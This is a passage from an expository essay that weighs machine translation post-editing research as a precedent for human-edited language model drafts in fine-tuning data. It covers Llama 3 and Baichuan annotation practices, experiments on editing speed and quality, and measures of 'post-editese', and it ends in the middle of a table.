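# Machine translation post-editing as a precedent for human-edited model drafts

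## What post-editing is, and how people edit model drafts for training data

Post-editing is the correction of a machine translation by a person to produce the final text. Translation agencies have offered it for decades, and the industry was holding conferences on the subject by 1981, as Green, Heer and Manning note in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013). More recently, companies that train large language models have started doing something similar, in which a model drafts an answer to a prompt, a person corrects the draft, and the corrected answer goes into the training data. Translation researchers have often compared post-edited text with text that people translated from scratch, without seeing a machine version. Such comparisons are much rarer for model answers, so the translation findings might help predict how edited training data will turn out, if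 the two activities are alike enough.

### What a post-editor does

The post-editor sees both the source text and the machine draft and usually works one sentence at a time, keeping the draft, changing it, or deleting it and translating from scratch. In Green and colleagues' experiment, each English sentence appeared with a suggestion from Google Translate already in the text box, and the translators could submit it unchanged, edit it or discard it.

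The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) defines the terms in standard 18587, *Translation services — Post-editing of machine translation output*. Ordinary translation involves a source text and a target text; post-editing adds the machine output between them. Full post-editing aims for a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims only for one that readers can understand. The standard's requirements apply only to full post-editing, and ISO now lists the standard as due for revision. In practice, agencies distinguish the two levels differently.

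Editors doing full post-editing have to produce something comparable to a human translation while changing as little of the draft as possible. Clients pay for post-editing because it is cheaper than translation, and industry guidelines commonly tell editors, even at the full level, to keep as much of the draft as they can. In addition to the ISO definition, *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees’ translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) includes one that describes post-editing as improving a machine translation "with a minimum of manual labor".

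In an example from Green and colleagues, the English source fragment comes from an encyclopedia article on schizophrenia and begins "The latter may range from loss of train of thought".

- Draft: *Celui-ci peut aller de la perte d'un train de la pensée*
- Edited: *Ceux-ci peuvent aller de la perte du fil de la pensée*

The draft uses the word for a railway train. The editor replaced it with *fil* ("thread"), the word French uses in this idiom, and changed the subject and verb from singular to plural. A light edit could have made only the first change. The other seven of the eleven words are unchanged from the draft, and nothing is wrong with them. Much of the later research is about whether a translator starting from scratch would have built the sentence the same way.

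Text translated without machine help still differs from text first written in the same language. The differences, such as simpler vocabulary and traces of the source language, are called translationese. Researchers coined the term "post-editese" for the features that distinguish post-edited text from text translated from scratch.

The draft about the train came from a statistical system, and the kind of system matters when reading older studies. Early commercial systems, from the late 1960s on, were rule-based. They applied dictionaries and grammars that linguists had written for a pair of languages. Statistical systems, which Google Translate used from 2006, instead built sentences from short phrases, using probabilities computed from large collections of existing translations. Google switched to a neural system in 2016. Neural systems process the whole source sentence and produce the translation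 word by word in context, which made drafts much more fluent. Large language models, the newest source of drafts, learn mainly from general text and translate when asked. A result about people repairing rule-based output may not hold for people reading a fluent draft from a language model.

### Where the example answers come from

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models that write code, defines the method as training on "manually annotated" pairs of input and output.

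Training works by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the example. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds about 3. Training adjusts the model so that the sum falls. Meta used this loss for its Llama 3 models, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, and counted only the tokens of the answer, leaving out those of the prompt.

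The loss formula has no term for who wrote a token. The average answer in Llama 3's fine-tuning data was about 310 tokens long. If an annotator replaces 40 tokens in a model draft of that length, the other 270 are still the model's, and the loss treats them the same as the 40 the annotator chose.

Developers can get example answers by paying people to write them. Meta, for example, asked annotators to write both questions and answers about video clips. Paying people to write answers is expensive, and the quality of each answer is limited by the annotator's knowledge of the subject.

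They can also have a model generate the answers. Meta did this chiefly by rejection sampling, in which the current model produces between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the best one becomes the training example. Most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data came from models, including more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, although it is described in the survey as "manually annotated". Meta lists "small amounts of human-curated data" last among its main sources. In early rounds the researchers found the generated data full of emojis, exclamation points and apologies, and wrote rules to filter or rebalance such examples.

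The remaining option combines the two by having a model write a draft and a person correct it. The result is an edited response, the counterpart of a post-edited translation.

### The editing step in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains one of the fuller public descriptions of such editing. Meta refined the models in six rounds and collected new human judgements in each. Annotators talked with the models. At each turn, two different models answered the same prompt, and the annotator chose the better answer and rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better".

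After annotators ranked the answers, Meta encouraged them to improve the one they had chosen, either by editing the text themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise the answer. When they did, the prompt had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

An "edited" answer in this scheme may therefore contain no words typed by a person. Post-editing has no close equivalent to that second option, and Meta does not separate the two kinds of edit in its figures. Meta also does not give the share of prompts that received an edit, saying only that it was "a portion" of the preference data.

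Meta seems to have used human edits to ordinary text answers in training Llama 3 more as judgements of quality than as text to copy. It used them to train the reward model, which scores answers and picks the winners in rejection sampling, to rate edited answers above unedited ones. The winning answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Edited answers as such are not listed among the main fine-tuning sources, though the small human-curated part might include some. Meta also used the latest preference data for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. It added a term with a weight of 0.2 that rewards reproducing the preferred answer, so the model was also trained to imitate an edited answer when that was the preferred one.

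In two other parts of the project, the work looks more like post-editing. To teach the model to use tools such as a search engine, annotators compared two candidate messages and, if both had major problems, edited one. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. Meta had first fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples so that annotators would have fewer edits to make. For conversations about images, annotators could edit the output of an unfinished version of the model, and these conversations did go into supervised fine-tuning. Meta replaced the drafting model with a better one as new data came in, so each generation of drafts came from a model trained partly on earlier edits. The researchers state that this increased the volume, efficiency and quality of annotation, but they give no measurements. When they collected preferences about images, they made editing optional,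 citing a trade-off between volume and quality.

Meta was warier of translated text and tried to keep machine-translated data out of fine-tuning to prevent translationese, citing earlier research on the problem. It made one exception, for synthetic mathematics problems, where the language is simple and its researchers found little or no loss of quality. Even so, translated reasoning problems made up 34.6% of the multilingual fine-tuning data.

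### What other developers disclose

*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct use of edits at Baichuan, a Chinese developer. Several models answer each prompt, and annotators rank the answers. If even the best answer falls short of the company's standard, the annotator has to edit it, and the edited version goes into both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. Annotators leave good drafts unchanged, so the edited answers should be mostly for prompts that the models handled worst. Annotators sometimes also see a model's critique of the draft, so a second piece of machine-written text can influence the edit.

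Both of those reports date from 2024, and there is less evidence from 2025 and 2026. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, released a dataset for which annotators edited model answers using other people's written feedback, though NVIDIA collected it to train specialised editing models. *EditCaption* (2026), whose subtitle includes "Human-Refined SFT" (supervised fine-tuning), covers the narrow task of writing instructions that describe how an image differs from an edited version of it. After two stages of training, human evaluators judged 70.25% of the larger model's instructions correct, and the rate of critical errors fell from 47.75% to 17.50%. The second stage was preference training, so the refined examples cannot be credited with the whole gain.

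Two reports on general-purpose models describe the models' fine-tuning data without mentioning human editors. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) lists public instruction data, prompts written by people, and synthetic material from stronger "teacher" models. *Motif 3* (2026) lists existing datasets from the Nemotron family, collected data, and synthetic data. For tasks that require the model to take many actions, the Motif developers found where an earlier model tended to fail and obtained "corrected actions or continuations" for similar cases. They do not say whether a person or a model made the corrections.

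A handful of reports cannot show how common editing is, and companies that employ editors don't have to disclose it. Lin and colleagues note that developers often treat this stage of training as proprietary and confidential. NVIDIA published its edits, so anyone can measure them. Meta and Baichuan confirm that annotators edited drafts, but they don't report how many answers the annotators changed or how much of each draft they kept, which are the two numbers a study of post-editing would normally start from.

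### The two activities side by side

In at least one line of work, post-editing translations and editing model drafts for training data are the same activity. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) examines how to train translation models on post-edited translations. The usual practice is to treat the edited version as a new reference translation (a human translation against which machine output is scored) and fine-tune on it, which leaves out what the editor has shown was wrong with the draft. The paper proposes treating each edit as a preference for the edited version over the draft, much like the upper part of Meta's ranking. The best results came from fine-tuning on the edited translations and then training on the preferences.

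Outside translation the correspondence is looser, but the parts line up as follows.

| | Post-editing | Editing for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Source text | Prompt |
| Machine draft | Machine translation | Draft answer |
| Editor | Post-editor | Annotator |
| Recipient | Reader | Trained model |

The two middle rows match fairly well. In both cases a person starts with a fluent or half-fluent text and has to decide what to leave alone. The outer rows match less well. A source text determines most of what its translation must convey, but a prompt may have many good answers with little in common. A slightly odd phrase that a reader can pass over also becomes a training target when a model is fine-tuned on the text.

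There are three main positions on how far the translation evidence applies to edited training data. The most favourable is that a competent editor with a decent draft produces text at least as good as text written from scratch, and that developers lose nothing by using it. The second is that edited text keeps traces of the machine draft even after careful correction, and that a model trained on it will learn them. The third is that translation is a poor guide, because correcting a translation of a fixed source is too different from correcting an open-ended answer.

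## The case that edited drafts are as good as text written from scratch

Proponents of post-editing argue that a good draft reduces routine work by supplying the terminology and a usable sentence, so the translator can focus more on whether the meaning is right. A translator can delete a bad draft and lose only the time spent reading it. If this is right, editing should be faster than translating from scratch, and the text should be as good or slightly better.

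Early trials had mixed results, and they often used few translators and did not test for statistical significance. Green and colleagues designed their experiment to resolve the uncertainty.

### The 2013 experiment

The experiment used 48 self-described professional translators, hired through the freelance site oDesk for about $50 each, with 16 for each of Arabic, French and German. The text was 27 English sentences from four Wikipedia paragraphs, two easy (the 1896 Olympics and the flag of Japan) and two hard (schizophrenia and the infinite monkey theorem). Each translator worked from scratch on one easy and one hard paragraph and corrected drafts of the other two. The drafts came from Google Translate in March 2012, when it was a statistical system. Translators could not return to a sentence after submitting it, and a timer submitted whatever they had typed if they stopped for three minutes.

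Each sentence had 16 translations in each language, some edited and some written from scratch. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared them in pairs. A worker saw the English sentence, a reference translation and two of the 16 candidates, and picked the better candidate or called a tie. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs per sentence, and the researchers asked for three judgements of each pair, for a total of 9,720 per language. An algorithm then used the judgements to rank the translations of each sentence.

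Translators differ a lot in speed and sentences differ a lot in difficulty, so a simple comparison of averages could mistake a few fast translators for an effect of the drafts. Green and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which estimate those differences together with the effect of editing. Leaving out additional predictors such as sentence length, their model of the time t that translator i spent on sentence j can be written as

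log tᵢⱼ = β₀ + aᵢ + bⱼ + (β₁ + cᵢ + dⱼ)·eᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where e is 1 if the translator had a draft and 0 otherwise. The terms a and b give each translator and each sentence a typical time of their own. The terms c and d allow drafts to help some translators, and some sentences, more than others. What remains is β₁, the average effect of having a draft, and ε, the unexplained part. A negative β₁ means that editing is faster. For quality they fitted a similar model to the ranks, without c and d, which their software did not support.

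Editing was faster in all three languages (p < 0.01 for Arabic and French and p < 0.001 for German, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if drafts had no effect). The crowd workers also ranked the edited translations higher, clearly for Arabic and French (p < 0.001) and less clearly for German (p < 0.05). Green and colleagues call the quality gain surprising and suspect that the German translators may have aimed for speed at the expense of quality. The paper gives test statistics but no percentages, so it is better evidence that drafts helped than of how much. Six of the 16 German translators, however, were faster on average without drafts.

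The researchers also tested whether the drafts primed the translators, making them more likely to use wording they had seen. They measured the edit distance between Google's draft and each translation of the same sentence, which they calculated as the fewest single-character insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one into the other. Translators working from scratch had never seen the draft, so their distances provide a baseline for how similar human and machine translations tend to be. In all three languages, the edited translations were much closer to the draft than those written from scratch (p < 0.001).

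The edited translations still differed from both the drafts and the translations from scratch, and Green and colleagues concluded that people start from the machine's wording and produce something new. They proposed using the corrections to retrain translation systems, an early version of what Meta and Baichuan now do with edited answers. As a group, the translations that stayed closer to the drafts also ranked higher, so priming does not count against the favourable view. But ranking single sentences cannot reveal a habit that only becomes visible across many texts, which is where researchers look for traces of the draft.

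The translators mostly liked the drafts. In a questionnaire afterwards, 69% said editing was faster, and 56% said the drafts were useful, while 15% disagreed. Nobody had told the translators where the drafts came from, and one described them as "far better than the ones of Google".

### How much time editing saves

Koponen's survey of the research, *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* (2016), found partly conflicting results on speed. One of the largest gains came from a trial at the software company Autodesk, where twelve professionals translated from English into French, Italian, German or Spanish. They translated 74% more words per hour when they edited drafts from a statistical system. Green and colleagues cite the same trial as a 74% cut in time, but translating 1.74 times as many words per hour cuts the time per word by 43% (1 − 1/1.74).

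Green and colleagues report that editing machine drafts at Adobe cut translation time by 22–51% on a job of about 2,000 words and by 40–45% on one of 200,000 words. The 2009 trial predates neural systems. Some of its drafts needed no changes, and others needed complete retranslation.

Gains like these depend on good drafts. According to Koponen, good drafts as of 2016 required certain language pairs and a system suited to the type of text, and the translator's familiarity with the tools may also have mattered. Translators at the European Commission rated most machine output from French into Spanish, Italian or Portuguese as reusable, but they found output from English into Finnish or Estonian good for ideas at best.

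The time saved by editing also depends on what translators would otherwise work with. In most experiments the comparison group has little more than a dictionary, whereas professionals usually have a translation memory, a database of earlier translations that supplies matches for new sentences. In the 2013 paper *Assessing Post-Editing Efficiency in a Realistic Translation Environment*, Läubli, Fishel and colleagues gave six translation students a memory of 176,957 entries. The students translated German car-marketing texts into French, with and without drafts from a statistical system built for that subject. The drafts reduced the average time per text by 17.4%, from 1,957 to 1,618 seconds. That is well under half the saving at Autodesk, though the use of students and marketing texts may account for some of the difference.

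Even with neural drafts, the time saved by editing varied with the type of text. *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?* (Jia, Carl and Wang, 2019) reports a test of 30 first-year postgraduate translation students in China. The students translated a patient leaflet, a dishwasher manual and two drinks brochures from English into Chinese, some from scratch and some by editing Google's neural output. Editing saved more than three seconds per word on the specialised texts, the leaflet and the manual, but the difference in time on the brochures was not significant. Editing reduced pausing for both kinds of text, which the researchers take as a sign of less mental effort. They suggest that specialised texts gain more because the draft supplies terms the translator would otherwise have to look up.

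People who pay for text written from scratch may sometimes get machine output instead. In this experiment, screen recordings showed that six of the students had run whole texts through machine translation and pasted in the result when they were supposed to be translating unaided. Jia and colleagues excluded those tasks.

The widest comparison across languages is *DivEMT* (2022), in which 18 professional translators, three per language, worked from English into six languages. In each language, they produced three versions of every document: one translated from scratch, one edited from a Google Translate draft (October 2021 version), and one edited from a draft by mBART-50, an open multilingual model. Both systems are neural. The table gives the increase in source words per minute over translation from scratch.

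| Target language | Google Translate drafts | mBART-50 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +119% | +61% |
| Italian | +96% | +95% |
| Arabic | +84% | +10% |
| Ukrainian | +71% | +14% |
| Turkish | +34% | +12% |
| Vietnamese | +32% | +23% |

Post-editing reduced translation time by between about 9% (Arabic with mBART-50) and 54% (Dutch with Google). Four of the 18 translators thought editing had slowed them down, although the logs showed that all of them worked faster. The amount they changed also varied widely. They left roughly a quarter of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, but only about 3% of the Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones.

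The better system gave larger gains in every language, though by only a point in Italian. But Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* quotes researchers who advise the translation industry not to expect slightly better automatic scores to bring significantly faster editing or better edited text.

*DivEMT* supports only the claim about time, because its researchers did not assess the quality of the finished translations.

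### Which version readers prefer

Company trials mostly favour editing on quality. Koponen reports that Autodesk's reviewers found all the translations fit to publish, and marked more of the sentences translated from scratch as needing correction than of the edited ones. In another experiment in her survey, two examiners applied the criteria of Australia's accreditation authority for translators, and both gave edited texts slightly higher marks on average. She concludes overall that editing can reach a similar quality and sometimes a better one. Exceptions include a trial at the language technology company Tilde, mentioned by Green and colleagues, where drafts reduced translation time but every translator had a higher error rate.

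Läubli and colleagues had two translation lecturers mark their students' work out of 20 without knowing which texts had been edited from machine drafts and which had been translated from scratch. On a company portrait, the edited versions averaged 15.7 and the others 13.5. On a letter, the averages were 15.0 and 14.0, and scores differed little on two texts made up of bullet points. The students then compared each other's sentences with a professional translator's. They preferred the professional's version to the from-scratch translations by 154 choices to 112, but to the edited ones by only 136 to 128, a gap that chance could easily produce. Even so, five of the six students said they preferred working without drafts.

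Two other experiments found the opposite when raters had to pick a favourite. In *Quality and Machine Translation*, Fiederer and O'Brien (2009) showed eleven German speakers, all with postgraduate training in translation, six versions of 30 sentences from a software manual. Three versions were translations from scratch and three were edited drafts from IBM WebSphere, a rule-based system. The raters, who did not know a machine had been involved, scored each sentence from 1 to 4.

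| | From scratch | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.44 | 3.43 |
| Accuracy | 3.32 | 3.47 |
| Style | 3.23 | 3.03 |
| Share of favourites | 63% | 37% |

The differences in accuracy and style are statistically significant. The raters found the edited sentences more accurate, but ten of the eleven still tended to prefer the ones translated from scratch. The editors' advantage in accuracy came from the 15 source sentences with few of the features known to trouble machine translation, such as slang and ambiguous grammar. On the other 15, accuracy was about level, and translators working from scratch scored significantly higher for clarity and style.

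Jia and colleagues found the same split with neural drafts. Four raters scored translations by six of the students for fluency and accuracy, and gave edited translations and those written from scratch about equal scores. When asked to pick the best version of each sentence, the raters chose one written from scratch 60.2% of the time and an edited one 33.7%. Each set contained three translations of each kind plus the raw draft, so random choice would have favoured neither kind. The gap was widest for the dishwasher manual (69.2% to 25%), the kind of text on which editing had saved the most time.

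The equal scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.03 for fluency and 0.07 for accuracy, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores that noisy could easily hide a real difference. The researchers suspect that raters made many of their choices based on style, which they had not been asked to score.

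Readers who have to weigh quality against cost may choose differently. In *Quality is in the eyes of the reviewer*, Guerberof Arenas describes a 2007 experiment by Bowker and Ehgoetz in which arts professors at the University of Ottawa considered speed, quality and price together. Twenty-one chose the edited translation and ten chose the human one. The sample is small, but a company ordering training data has to make the same kind of choice.

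### Eleven ways to collect translations

More recently, Liu, Riley and colleagues at Google compared eleven ways to get good translations for training and testing their systems (*Beyond Human-Only*, 2024). They used 460 English paragraphs, translated into German, and 1,175 Chinese sentences, translated into English, from WMT23, the 2023 edition of an annual machine translation competition.

The comparison started with two human translations and two machine drafts. The human translations, both written from scratch, were the competition's original reference and a new one that Google commissioned from professionals. The best machine draft came from GPT-4 for German and from a competition entry, also built on large language models, for English. The middling draft came from an unnamed online service that represented conventional machine translation, which in 2023 was almost certainly neural. The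 researchers left some versions unedited and gave others to one human editor, to two human editors in turn, or to a language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which rewrote the text using feedback on the errors.

The quality measure was Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which expert raters mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. A formula converts the marks into a score for each segment, and lower scores are better.

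| First version | Editor | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human reference | None | 2.80 | 5.63 |
| New human translation | None | 3.79 | 2.05 |
| New human translation | One person | 3.53 | 1.91 |
| New human translation | Two people in turn | 3.70 | 1.82 |
| New human translation | Gemini | 2.76 | 1.82 |
| Best machine draft | None | 3.30 | 2.22 |
| Best machine draft | One person | 2.98 | 1.87 |
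| Best machine draft | Gemini | 3.36 | 1.94 |
| Middling machine draft | None | 6.45 | 3.98 |
| Middling machine draft | One person | 3.83 | 2.23 |
| Middling machine draft | Gemini | 4.02 | 2.45 |

Only two methods reached the top group, as judged by significance tests, in both language pairs: a person editing the best machine draft, and Gemini editing the new human translation. Editing the best machine draft beat the new human translation in both pairs (2.98 against 3.79, and 1.87 against 2.05, where lower is better). It also scored better than a human translation that a second person had checked, so the extra review does not explain the whole advantage.

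Whether edited drafts are as good as text written from scratch depends on who wrote the text. In English–German, the original reference scored slightly better than the edited GPT-4 drafts. In Chinese–English, the original reference was the worst of the eleven translations, behind even the unedited output of the middling system. The two sets of human translations differ from each other more than either of Google's own human translations differs from the edited version of the best draft. Liu and colleagues say they lacked the budget to investigate this variation.

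The researchers think mixed methods succeed because people and machines detect different errors. Human editors changed 68.3% of the GPT-4 segments but only 35.4% of the new human translations into German, although the human translations had the worse score. The researchers suggest that human editors miss mistakes in human text because they follow familiar patterns, while the less familiar patterns of machine text make mistakes easier to notice. This would help explain why an edited draft might be better than what either the person or the machine would produce alone.

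Human editing of GPT-4 drafts raised the share of German segments with no marked errors from 33.5% to 45.7%, but reduced the number of major errors by only 4.3%. Editing the middling drafts reduced major errors by 41.3%, though the finished text was no better than the new human translation in either language pair.

The cost figures are less reliable than the quality scores. Liu and colleagues put the price of an edited machine draft at 0.6 times that of a human translation, a human translation with one human edit at 1.6 times, and one with two edits at 2.2 times. Google keeps the actual prices confidential, so these figures all assume that editing costs about 60% as much as translating. The Autodesk result implies a similar percentage. Judging by time alone, it would be between 46% and 76% for the Google drafts in *DivEMT*, and 83% for the students with a translation memory.

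The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other languages or kinds of text. They also used early language models, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models should produce better drafts, but they might also leave less for a human editor to add, and the scores above can't show which effect is larger.

### Whether error scores miss style

Critics object that a text can be free of errors and still be worse to read. Two of the experiments above seem to support this, since raters preferred translations written from scratch even when the edited versions were equally or more accurate.

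The editors' instructions partly explain the gap in style. Fiederer and O'Brien used translations from an earlier experiment whose editors had instructions not to change accurate and acceptable text just to improve its style. Jia and colleagues gave their students guidelines that allowed the style to fall short of a native-speaking translator's. Editors who follow such instructions will leave clumsy but correct sentences alone, and raters will notice. The same editors might have closed the gap if asked to improve the style.

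Some of the favourable results also took style into account. The lecturers who marked the car-marketing texts scored expression and translation strategy along with grammar and accuracy. Green's crowd workers chose the better translation overall, so they could reward style. MQM also has a category for style. In Liu and colleagues' English–German data, raters marked 45 major and 178 minor style errors in the unedited GPT-4 drafts, and 54 major and 190 minor ones in the new human translations. The GPT-4 drafts had more minor fluency errors, however, with 439 against 242.

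These replies answer well the claim that edited sentences are individually clumsier. They are weaker against the objection that edited texts are too much alike. A rater marking errors has no reason to mark a correct phrase, even if it appears in many other translations. Liu and colleagues themselves note earlier evidence that edited translations are simpler and more uniform than human ones.

Asking editors to work on style would also presumably reduce the time saved, because an editor who rewrites correct sentences keeps less of the draft. A developer therefore can't assume that the fastest editing will also produce the best-written text.

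### What this view predicts for edited responses

None of these experiments involved answers to prompts, so applying their results to model drafts is an inference. If model drafts behave like machine translations, an annotator who knows the subject and starts from a mostly correct draft should produce an answer at least as accurate as one written from scratch, and in less time. At 60% of the price, the budget for 1,000 answers from scratch would pay for about 1,667 edited ones. The advantage should be largest for factual or technical answers, where a draft saves the annotator from looking things up, and smaller for general prose.

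The quality advantage of editing should also shrink as the drafts get worse. In Google's comparison, editing a middling draft gave no better quality than translating from scratch, although it was still cheaper under the researchers' assumption. Baichuan's annotators mainly edit answers to the prompts that the models handled worst, where the translation results give the least reason to expect a benefit. Meta's annotators start from the better of two drafts, whatever its quality, which is closer to the conditions in which editing did well.

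The students who pasted in machine translations suggest another reason to favour editing. An annotator paid to write an answer unaided can secretly get one from a chatbot. A developer that supplies the draft at least knows which model wrote it and can measure how much the annotator changed.

Models could also edit human drafts. Gemini's corrections of human translations scored as well as human corrections of machine drafts, or slightly better, with no additional human work. A developer that already has human-written answers might therefore get more from having a model correct them than from paying a second person to do it.

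If edited drafts are as good as text written from scratch, they should also work as well for training. If two copies of the same base model were fine-tuned, one on edited responses and the other on an equal number of responses written from scratch by equally skilled people, raters should find the first model's answers at least as good as the second's. If the two datasets cost the same instead, the first model should do better because it would have more examples.

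## The case that edited text keeps traces of the machine draft

Suppose a translation system translates "there are" with the same phrase nine times out of ten, while translators working without the system use that phrase about half the time. Each use is correct, so an editor has no reason to change any particular one. The edited texts will then contain the phrase more often than human translations do, even if every editor works carefully.

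People who believe that drafts leave traces can therefore accept most of the evidence on quality. Their claim is about how often certain features appear, and they test it by counting those features over whole collections of text. If the draft causes the difference, the counts for edited text should fall between those for translation from scratch and those for unedited machine output.

### Toral's four measures

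Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, ran a test of this kind on three existing datasets:

- **Taraxü** contains news translated from German into English, English into German and Spanish into German, with 101 to 272 sentences per direction. The drafts came from two rule-based and two statistical systems.
- **IWSLT**, from a series of competitions in translating speech, contains 600 sentences of subtitles translated from English into German and French. The drafts came from statistical and neural systems.
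- **Microsoft's dataset** contains 1,000 sentences of Chinese news translated into English. The editors corrected neural drafts from Google Translate.

English–German appears twice, so the five translation directions give six comparisons. Editors did full post-editing on the Chinese news and light editing on the rest.

Toral took his measures from older research on translationese, where researchers call traces of the source language "interference". Two of the measures concern vocabulary. The type-token ratio is

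type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

"The dog chased the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. Translation systems tend to prefer whichever rendering was most common in their training data, so Toral expected machine output to have a lower ratio than human translation, and edited text to inherit some of the difference. Lexical density is

lexical density = number of content words / total number of words

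where content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A low density means that more of the text consists of words like "the" and "of".

The other two measures concern interference. For each sentence, Toral calculated

length ratio = |source length − translation length| / source length

in characters, and averaged the results. A translator who rephrases freely will often end up with a longer or shorter sentence, so a low ratio suggests that the translation follows the source closely.

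For the last measure he replaced every word with its part of speech, leaving only sequences such as "determiner, noun, verb". He then trained a simple language model on such sequences from about 100 megabytes of news in each language. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sequence. A perplexity of 5 means that, on average, the next item is as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely ones. For a translation T the measure is

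difference = PP(T, source-language model) − PP(T, target-language model)

A translation with the typical grammar of the target language is much easier to predict from target-language patterns than from source-language ones. A small difference in predictability means that the word order resembles that of the source language.

The table shows how far edited text and raw machine output were below or above translation from scratch. Each cell lists the edited text first.

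| Texts | Type-token ratio | Lexical density | Length ratio | Part-of-speech difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English news | −2.1% / −2.9% | −1.0% / −0.8% | −38.5% / −36.9% | −13.8% / −33.7% |
| English–German news | −1.8% / −3.6% | −2.5% / −0.7% | −33.4% / −38.5% | −11.3% / −32.3% |
| Spanish–German news | −1.3% / −5.9% | −4.3% / −4.5% | −25.2% / −21.0% | −8.6% / −20.7% |
| English–German subtitles | −3.9% / −10.9% | −3.5% / −5.1% | −3.4% / −18.8% | −6.3% / −18.7% |
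| English–French subtitles | −1.2% / −6.0% | −1.2% / −0.9% | +6.7% / −10.9% | −2.0% / −11.1% |
| Chinese–English news | −4.8% / −7.0% | −0.5% / −2.4% | −9.9% / −9.1% | −3.3% / −3.1% |

The type-token ratio fits the prediction best. Edited text was less varied than translation from scratch in all six comparisons, and raw output was less varied still, though the gap for edited Spanish–German text was not statistically significant. The part-of-speech measure gives the same order in every comparison except the Chinese news. For German–English, the difference in perplexity was 5.12 for translation from scratch, about 4.4 for edited text and about 3.4 for raw output. Toral's explanation is that editors add variety and rearrange sentences, but less than they would if they translated without the draft, because it primes them.

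Lexical density is weaker evidence that edited text keeps traces of the draft. It was lower in edited text than in human translation in every comparison, but in half of them it was also lower than in the draft itself. In the English–German news, the draft was only 0.7% below human translation and the edited version was 2.5% below, so most of that loss can't have come from the draft. The length ratio doesn't support the case at all for English–French subtitles, where edited sentences differed more from the source in length than human translations did.

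The traces also depended on the type of system. In the subtitles, drafts from the newer neural systems had a less varied vocabulary than statistical drafts, and so did the text edited from them. In German, edited neural drafts were 4.2% less varied than translation from scratch, compared with 3.5% for edited statistical drafts. In French, the figures were 1.9% and 0.7%. Neural drafts also followed the source's word order much less closely, and so did the edited text, which made its grammar more natural.

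### Problems with the comparison

Toral points out a flaw in each dataset. The Taraxü news was first written in Czech, and the German, English and Spanish "sources" were themselves translations. The human translators worked from the Czech, while the machines worked from these translations. The length and word order of a German source sentence, for example, could not have influenced the human translation. The largest length differences in the table, from 25% to 39%, all come from this dataset and may have little to do with editing.

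In the subtitle dataset, professionals edited the drafts, but the translations from scratch came from volunteers who only had to be fluent in both languages. Non-professionals tend to translate more literally, which could explain the odd French result on length. This tendency could also mean that professional translations would have shown a larger gap.

In the Chinese dataset, the raw output came from Microsoft's system, which was substantially better than the Google Translate drafts that the editors corrected. The two figures in each cell of that row are therefore based on different systems. The software that labels parts of speech was also less accurate for Chinese than for the other languages.

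Light editing is another possible explanation, since it leaves more of the draft in place. But the largest loss of variety in edited text was in the Chinese news, the only comparison with full editing. Less variety also need not mean lower quality. Toral assumes for most of the paper that more varied text is better, but acknowledges that technical translation often calls for consistent wording.

### Real translation jobs

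Researchers who want both a from-scratch and a post-edited translation of the same text usually have to create them, because clients don't order the same translation twice. Volkart and Bouillon (2022), in *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context*, instead used press releases that the European Investment Bank translated from English into French before and after it adopted neural machine translation. The translators were professionals doing their normal work, and the edited texts received full post-editing.

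The two sets of translations have different source texts, which weakens the comparison. The type-token ratio of the edited set was 6.1% lower than that of the other set, but the ratio of its English sources was already 4.4% lower. Much of the apparent effect of editing may have come from differences between the press releases.

Word translation entropy reduces this problem because it measures variety relative to the source. For a source word s with n different renderings, where pᵢ is the share of occurrences that received rendering i, it is

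H(s) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A word that translators always render the same way has an entropy of 0. If they use two renderings equally often, the entropy is −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. If they use one of the two 90% of the time, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. The type-token ratio would hardly change in a long text, because both renderings still appear.

The pilot used this measure on 20 adverbs, whose translations the researchers extracted partly by hand. Average entropy was 1.57 bits in translation from scratch and 1.42 in edited text, a difference too small to be statistically significant with so few words. Entropy was lower in edited text for some adverbs, such as "therefore" (1.66 bits, down from 2.46), and higher for others, such as "already" (1.31 bits, up from 0.67).

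Volkart and Bouillon (2024), in *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, automated the calculation and extended it to all content words that occurred at least three times in both sets of sources. They added texts from a sports organisation in Switzerland and from an insurance company. The drafts came from several neural systems, some customised. They also produced raw machine output for the two English–French datasets, but the insurer did not allow them to run its texts through an online system.

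| Texts | From scratch | Edited | Raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment bank, English–French | 1.34 bits | −1.5% | −21.6% |
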